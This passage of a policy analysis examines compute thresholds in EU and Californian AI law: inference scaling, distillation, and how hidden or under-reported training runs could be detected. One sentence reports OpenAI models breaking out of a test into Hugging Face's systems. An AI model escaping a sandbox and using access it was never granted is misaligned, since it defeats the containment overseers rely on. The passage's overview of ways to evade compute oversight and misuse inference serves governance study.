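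Falling prices will make the route cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly, even though users pay for inference each time. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis index at a given score falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though his estimates vary enormously. But cheaper chips would also make the larger model cheaper to train and run. They would lower the bill for 10,000 answers without changing the number of answers at which the smaller model stops saving compute.

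### Risks that need only a few answers

High costs per answer don't offer much protection against someone who needs only a few answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a person who wants information on obtaining chemical or biological weapons. If that person can pay for a lot of inference, more models may be capable enough to help. One hundred high-effort answers at 14 cents each cost $14. Even an answer that used a million times the ordinary compute would cost about $140.

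Anyone can download an open-weight model below the threshold and run it for longer than its developer ever did. Ord thinks heavy inference makes open or stolen weights less useful for large-scale deployment, because the user still has to pay for the inference. But running the model on a handful of tasks costs little.

Cyberattacks seem to fit this route better than biological weapons do. An agent can test an exploit on a copy of the target program, see that it failed and try again. Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Checking instructions for making a pathogen, by contrast, requires laboratory work, which is slow and may be dangerous. A model might still reason past some obstacles in biology, but a user who ran it 1,000 times wouldn't know which answer works.

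A training-compute threshold is therefore less reliable for risks where one success is enough. It still offers more protection against harms that require millions of answers, such as large-scale fraud, because an attacker who relies on heavy inference has to pay for it on every answer.

### Where the gains stop

Extra inference eventually stops helping. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* says the trade-off between training and inference often works only over a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every period he examined. But in most of his benchmarks, newer models could use more tokens before their scores peaked, so a limit measured on older models may be too low for newer ones.

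*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's score may stop rising because the test limits the number of turns or the time allowed. A regulator shouldn't conclude that the model has reached its limit unless the test actually let it use more compute.

Gains also depend on how well someone can check the answers. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified mathematical model of a system that generates several answers and picks the highest-scoring one. In this model, extra inference beats extra training when the scoring is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that in AISI's tests, extra compute helped most where agents could check their own work. On HealthBench, a set of medical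 tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

The model also needs enough ability to start with. It can't always infer a fact it never learned. A search tool may supply the fact, but the model still has to interpret the results correctly and catch its own mistakes. A weak model that loses track of a long task will often use extra tokens to continue in the wrong direction. Heavy inference therefore works better for a developer just below a threshold than for one with a much weaker model.

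### Inference after training and inference inside it

Ord distinguishes between inference during deployment, when a finished model answers questions, and inference during training, when a developer uses a model's answers to improve that model or train another. He expects the two to affect thresholds differently.

Inference during deployment weakens the link between training compute and capability. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. Villalobos and Atkinson thought such a thousandfold reduction in training compute likely only for tasks whose answers are easy to check or, at most, when several techniques are combined. Ruiloba Portilla thinks his own results slightly weaken Ord's worry, because a model's training compute seems to limit how much it can gain from inference. Ord's example is a reasonable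 warning about coding or mathematics, but little evidence supports it as a general rule.

Ord doesn't want to abandon thresholds. Models above a threshold can use extra inference too, so he expects the most capable models to still be ones trained with a lot of compute. But a regulator can't tell from this whether a model below the threshold has become dangerous.

Developers who use inference during training can spend the extra compute once instead of on every answer. They have a model produce answers using a lot of inference compute, then train a new model to give equally good answers with less. If this succeeds, they can use the new model to produce still better answers and repeat the process. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification.

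DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. A neural network guided a search through possible moves, and the search played better than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to imitate the search's choices and repeated the process over 29 million games. The final system's estimated Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185. Without search it still reached 3,055, which is professional level, so training had given the network much of the benefit of the search.

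Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but most uses of language models have neither. As of October 2025, Ord hadn't seen any company use the full process successfully with language models. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for it now exist, because inference is getting cheaper and developers are training smaller models on more data. He can't tell from public data whether anyone is doing it.

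Ord says that inference during training counts as training compute and would take a model over the EU's threshold. Counting it this way fits the EU's rules, but not clearly the American ones. Whether it would take a model over the threshold depends on how much data the developer needs. In the worked example, one million high-effort answers would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, raising the total from 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold. A million answers may be too few to improve a general-purpose model much, but they might be enough for one narrow skill.

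For models above the threshold, Ord worries more about secrecy. He believes the EU's duties begin only when a model reaches the European market, though the guidelines leave this unclear. If he is right, a company could make its internal models much stronger without anyone outside knowing. Ord wants companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. He also sees secrecy as a reason to consider regulating companies instead of individual models.

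### Why thresholds leave inference out

A developer can't estimate how much compute inference will use before it trains a model, because users decide how many questions they ask and how long the model works on each. If the weights are open, the developer may never learn how much was used.

Adding up all inference compute would also penalise popular models. If the small model in the worked example gave 300 million ordinary answers a day, its inference would pass 10^25 FLOP in about six months, even though the model would be no more capable than on its first day. To avoid this, a law would have to count compute per answer or per task, which varies from one use to the next.

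Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses 10^11 operations per request, and a developer raises this to 10^15. They treat the increase as three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and equate it to two orders of magnitude of training compute, which puts the model at 10^26 FLOP.

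A bigger problem is the starting figure of 10^11 operations, which is roughly the compute a model of this size uses for one token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would already be about 1,000 times above their normal level, so regulators couldn't apply the rule without first defining a normal answer. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves doubt that heavy inference will be economical enough to cause much evasion. They also note that hundreds of models exceed 10^23 FLOP, which is too many for regulators to watch for heavy use in mathematics and coding.

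A simpler option Ord mentions is a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models whose post-training prepares them for long reasoning. A developer would know in advance whether it applied. But Ord thinks it would complicate the law and make the threshold less clear. Reasoning training is also so common now that the lower threshold would probably cover most serious developers.

### Testing, deployment duties and limits on use

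Regulators could keep the current threshold and require tests with large inference budgets. The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers to account for inference compute when they assess models above the threshold. Ord suggests going further and basing thresholds on capability tests that assume a large inference budget. He thinks the AI Act would allow this, while California would have to change SB 53.

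The main objection is cost. When each doubling of the budget adds about the same gain, testers have no obvious place to stop, and hard tasks need many repeated runs. At AISI's average of $10 a run, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000, or about $100,000 at ten times the budget. Governments can afford this for a few dozen models, though designing good tasks and paying staff would cost more. AISI also suggests tracking the cost per success and finding the budget that minimizes it. That helps testers avoid waste, but an attacker may be willing to pay more for a single success.

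Governments could also place duties on companies that provide large amounts of inference, whatever model they run. Ansari finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services already record how many tokens each request uses, so they could report heavy use without building a new system. This could help with risks that grow with the number of users, but it would burden companies that answer millions of harmless questions and miss a small group running one dangerous task. Ord adds that companies can spread inference across many data centres more easily than training, which makes the total harder for governments to track.

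Limits on use would address small groups more directly. A provider could check a customer's identity before allowing very long runs, limit how much compute each account can use, or require approval for advanced cyber work. Ansari thinks the basic technology for these controls is available today. But a user could split a task across several accounts, and a provider that monitors closely enough to catch this would also see a lot of private activity. The controls would also delay security researchers, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it.

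None of these controls affects someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Regulators need high-budget tests of these models before release, because developers can't withdraw the weights afterwards. But these laws don't require a developer below the threshold to run such tests, and by the time the European Commission had tested and designated a released model, anyone could have downloaded the weights.

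## Hiding or under-reporting a training run, and how it is detected

A developer that avoids a threshold lawfully can report its compute truthfully, but one that crosses a threshold and wants to avoid the resulting duties has to hide the training run or under-report its compute. Both are risky, because a large run leaves records with cloud companies, chip sellers, electricity suppliers and accountants, and many employees know about it. But regulators rarely see those records today.

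### Relying on the developer's own figure

According to Ansari's comparison of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, all three rely on compute figures from developers, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

In the EU, Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers to document the compute and energy they used to train a general-purpose model, and to give the AI Office that documentation on request. This also applies below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, except to free and open-source models. A provider that hides that its model crossed the threshold may therefore have to put a false number in writing. According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a provider that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

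California's SB 53 relies more on developers to identify themselves. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists no duty to report a compute figure. A company that has crossed 10^26 operations could therefore hide it by publishing nothing.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say California trusts companies to disclose evidence and relies on government bodies to verify it, but they think the state still has to strengthen its capacity for assessment. The vetoed SB 1047 included third-party audits, but SB 53 doesn't. SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, predicted in February that the audits could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

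Europe has a similar gap. In a November open letter, civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### How large a run is

To see what a regulator could look for, take Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. It performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that over a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips it needs for 10^26 FLOP is

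10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

The power estimates below allow 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which covers the chip, its share of the server and the cooling.

| | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s running for 100 days | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 6.9 million |
| Power | 41 megawatts | 4 megawatts |
| Electricity over the whole run | 97 gigawatt-hours | 9.7 gigawatt-hours |

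A 41-megawatt site needs a large grid connection and conspicuous cooling equipment. Four megawatts is an ordinary load for a commercial data centre, and 2,900 chips might fill only part of the building. The EU's threshold is therefore much harder to police by physical signs than the American one. Newer chips make both thresholds harder to police this way, because the same training run needs fewer chips and less power.

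A hardware rule can easily miss the training runs it is meant to catch. According to Ansari, President Biden's revoked order also required reports on clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations a second and had fast networking. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, more than three times as many as the 10^26 run in the table uses.

### Cloud records, chip sales and accounts

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company records how many it used, for how long and how they were connected. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as possible today, because cloud companies already keep these records for billing and fraud detection. The companies could also warn a customer, or a regulator, when the customer's chip-hours reach a set fraction of a threshold. Half the EU's threshold, for example, is about 3.5 million H100-hours by the figures above.

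Chip-hours alone don't show whether a customer is training a model or using one to answer users' questions. Ansari cites classifiers that used signs such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. That result comes from settings where the customer cooperates.

Cloud records are also incomplete, because each cloud company's records cover only its own customers, and none cover data centres that developers own. Mondaq describes the Commission's power to demand information as directed at model providers, so the Commission would probably have to ask the developer for its cloud invoices. It could still compare those invoices with the reported compute.

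When a developer buys chips for its own data centre, the purchase appears in its accounts and the seller's records. This applies to a purchase of 29,000 H100s (about $725 million at an assumed price of $25,000 each) and to one of 2,900 (about $73 million). But none of the four laws creates a register of chips, and Ansari notes that American export controls provide no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale.

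Owning enough chips for a large run doesn't prove that a company carried one out, since it may use them to serve customers. An auditor can get a better idea of whether it did by comparing the company's chip purchases, rent and electricity bills with the work it has declared.

### Power meters and satellites

Electricity use gives a regulator a rough check on reported compute. Suppose a provider documents 9 × 10^24 FLOP and 20 gigawatt-hours. Under the table's assumptions, that much electricity is enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Older chips or poor utilisation, for example, could explain the difference, but the Commission would have a reason to ask about it.

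A power meter may also show what kind of work the chips are doing. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations many thousands of times, so a cluster's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that tracks this rhythm in simulated data. With at least two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs at sites whose operators had declared only inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures assume that the operator does nothing else to hide the training.

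That fills part of a gap, since Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for this kind of monitoring in April 2026. The method still needs testing on real data centres. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, many alarms could be wrong if undeclared training is rare. If a regulator checked 1,000 sites and ten were training in secret, it would get about ten correct alarms and ten false ones. An alarm also shows only that training occurred, so the regulator would still have to work out whether it crossed a threshold.

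Satellites can photograph large buildings, and infrared sensors can detect heat from an undeclared data centre, but neither can show what the chips are calculating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks. The images are most useful for finding unknown sites, whereas a company that under-reports a run has probably used a known one.

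### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more demanding check called "compute accounting". The developer shows that its declared work adds up to the full capacity of its data centres, and that none of this work contributed to a run above the threshold.

Suppose a company has 40,000 H100s. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, they can perform about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company's records account for 90% of this, the remaining 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP is enough for a secret run at the EU threshold of 10^25 but not at the American threshold of 10^26. The company would have to account for about 93% of its capacity to rule out a secret run at the EU threshold, and about 28% to rule out one at the American threshold.

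A false record could defeat this check, so someone has to test the records too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes repeating parts of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that the job took place. Special hardware could also keep the records, but Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread, so regulators can't count on them soon.

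### Estimating the compute behind a released model

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute after its release. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German magazine article, reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, gives the same result. This estimate was possible because Meta published both numbers. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but the amount of training data usually has to come from the developer.

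For closed models, outsiders may know neither number. In November 2026 David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That is about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Some of the difference reflects real growth, because GPT-5 came out more than a year earlier and frontier compute has been growing about fivefold a year. But Sacks was also giving a round number in a policy argument.

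Estimates this rough can show that a model is far above a threshold, but they can't show which side of it a model near the threshold falls on. A model's performance can't show this either, because developers differ so much in how efficiently they use compute. If a model is surprisingly strong for its low reported compute, a regulator has reason to ask questions but doesn't have proof that the figure is false.

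### Training spread over many sites

In the MIRI study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) judges that a frontier model could feasibly be trained on hardware spread over many small sites, and recommends countermeasures.

One countermeasure is chip tracking, which tells a regulator who holds advanced chips, wherever they are, so that it can add up one owner's total. Forensic accounting similarly traces spending through purchases, leases and electricity bills. Rahman also recommends setting cluster thresholds by memory as well as computing power. Low thresholds would bring more small sites under supervision, but also more universities and ordinary businesses. Rahman's remaining countermeasure, whistleblowing, works regardless of how a company arranges its chips.

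### Training abroad and internal use

The AI Act applies to a model trained outside the EU if the provider sells it in the EU. It also covers non-European providers that supply the European market, as 高 (2026) points out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's first requests for information, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But it is harder to inspect a foreign data centre or interview its staff, so the Commission would depend more on documents and on its power to keep the model off the EU market.

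California's definition applies to whoever trains the model and sets no condition on where the chips are. A Californian company therefore can't avoid it by renting a data centre abroad. A foreign company with no business in the state is probably beyond the state's reach.

The gap is wider for models that a company never sells. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines are less clear on this, as they are on unreleased teacher models. If Huijts is right, a company could legally leave a very large model unreported as long as it used the model only for its own research.

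In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post, 高 reports. California's SB 53 didn't cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation.

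### The people who know

A developer can't carry out a large run alone. Researchers plan it, engineers keep the chips working, finance staff pay for it, and lawyers decide whether to notify anyone. If each of n people independently has a probability q of reporting the concealment, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)^n

If each person had a 1% chance of revealing the run, 50 people would keep the secret 61% of the time and 300 people only 5% of the time. Real employees don't decide independently, and many who work on a run don't know its total compute or what the company told the regulator. Baker and colleagues therefore say that how well whistleblowing works depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A run near 10^25 FLOP probably needs fewer people, which is another reason the lower threshold is harder to police.

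People are more likely to come forward when they are protected. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an AI Office tool that lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions. Companies that build products on another company's model have a separate channel. The general public's complaint form isn't anonymous and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers.

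California requires frontier developers to give staff an anonymous way to report problems internally. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and once the employee shows a violation, the company must prove it had legitimate reasons for its actions. The court may also award attorneys' fees, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

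Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The enacted text protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Accountants and data-centre technicians who notice an undeclared run are among the most useful witnesses for detecting concealment, but they might not qualify and would then have to rely on California's general employment law.

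### Fines and lost sales

At the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Few companies would risk that to avoid the cost of compliance. An order to withdraw the model might hurt even more. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could do more damage than a fine.

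California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The National Law Review says this penalty applies to large frontier developers, which by definition have more than $500 million in revenue, so the fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a developer's revenue. A company that concealed a run would probably commit several violations, but the fine alone is still a weak deterrent.

Developers also have commercial reasons not to hide a training run. A developer can't sell a model whose existence is secret. It can sell the model openly and lie only about the compute, but the false figure then has to be consistent with its cloud bills, its technical documentation and what it tells investors about its chips. Business customers may ask about the model's legal status before building products on it, because they could lose access at short notice if the truth came out.

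### No known enforcement over compute

As of early December 2026, no regulator is publicly known to have penalised a company over its compute reporting. As Mondaq describes them, the AI Office's first formal requests covered copyright, training-data summaries and safety, but not compute. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office does expect providers to have checked for themselves whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which include the compute threshold.

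In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. Arab48 notes that a request doesn't establish a breach. Uuk says the Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about safety incidents.

The absence of cases may mean that developers report honestly, or that nobody has checked. The Commission's powers are still new, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes one of its officials as saying that it intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Researchers and civil-society groups had urged it to use penalties where appropriate. A few compute audits would make the threat of penalties more credible, even if every audited figure were correct.

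### Companies and states

These deterrents work best on a commercial developer, which needs customers, investors and cloud contracts, and whose employees are free to leave. A state-backed developer may have none of these constraints. A government could supply its own electricity, keep the chips in a military facility, punish anyone who talks, and use the model without selling it. Fines wouldn't matter to it, and the AI Act doesn't cover AI used only for military or national-security purposes.

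Verification between states therefore needs other methods. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, while the other layers could provide some assurance with little preparation.

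Ansari argues that hardware for this purpose needs to reveal tampering, as the seals and cameras of international nuclear inspectors do, but doesn't have to make it impossible. For a company under the EU or American laws, a regulator doesn't need even this hardware at first. Asking for the cloud invoices, electricity bills and training logs behind a reported figure would make a false one much harder to maintain.
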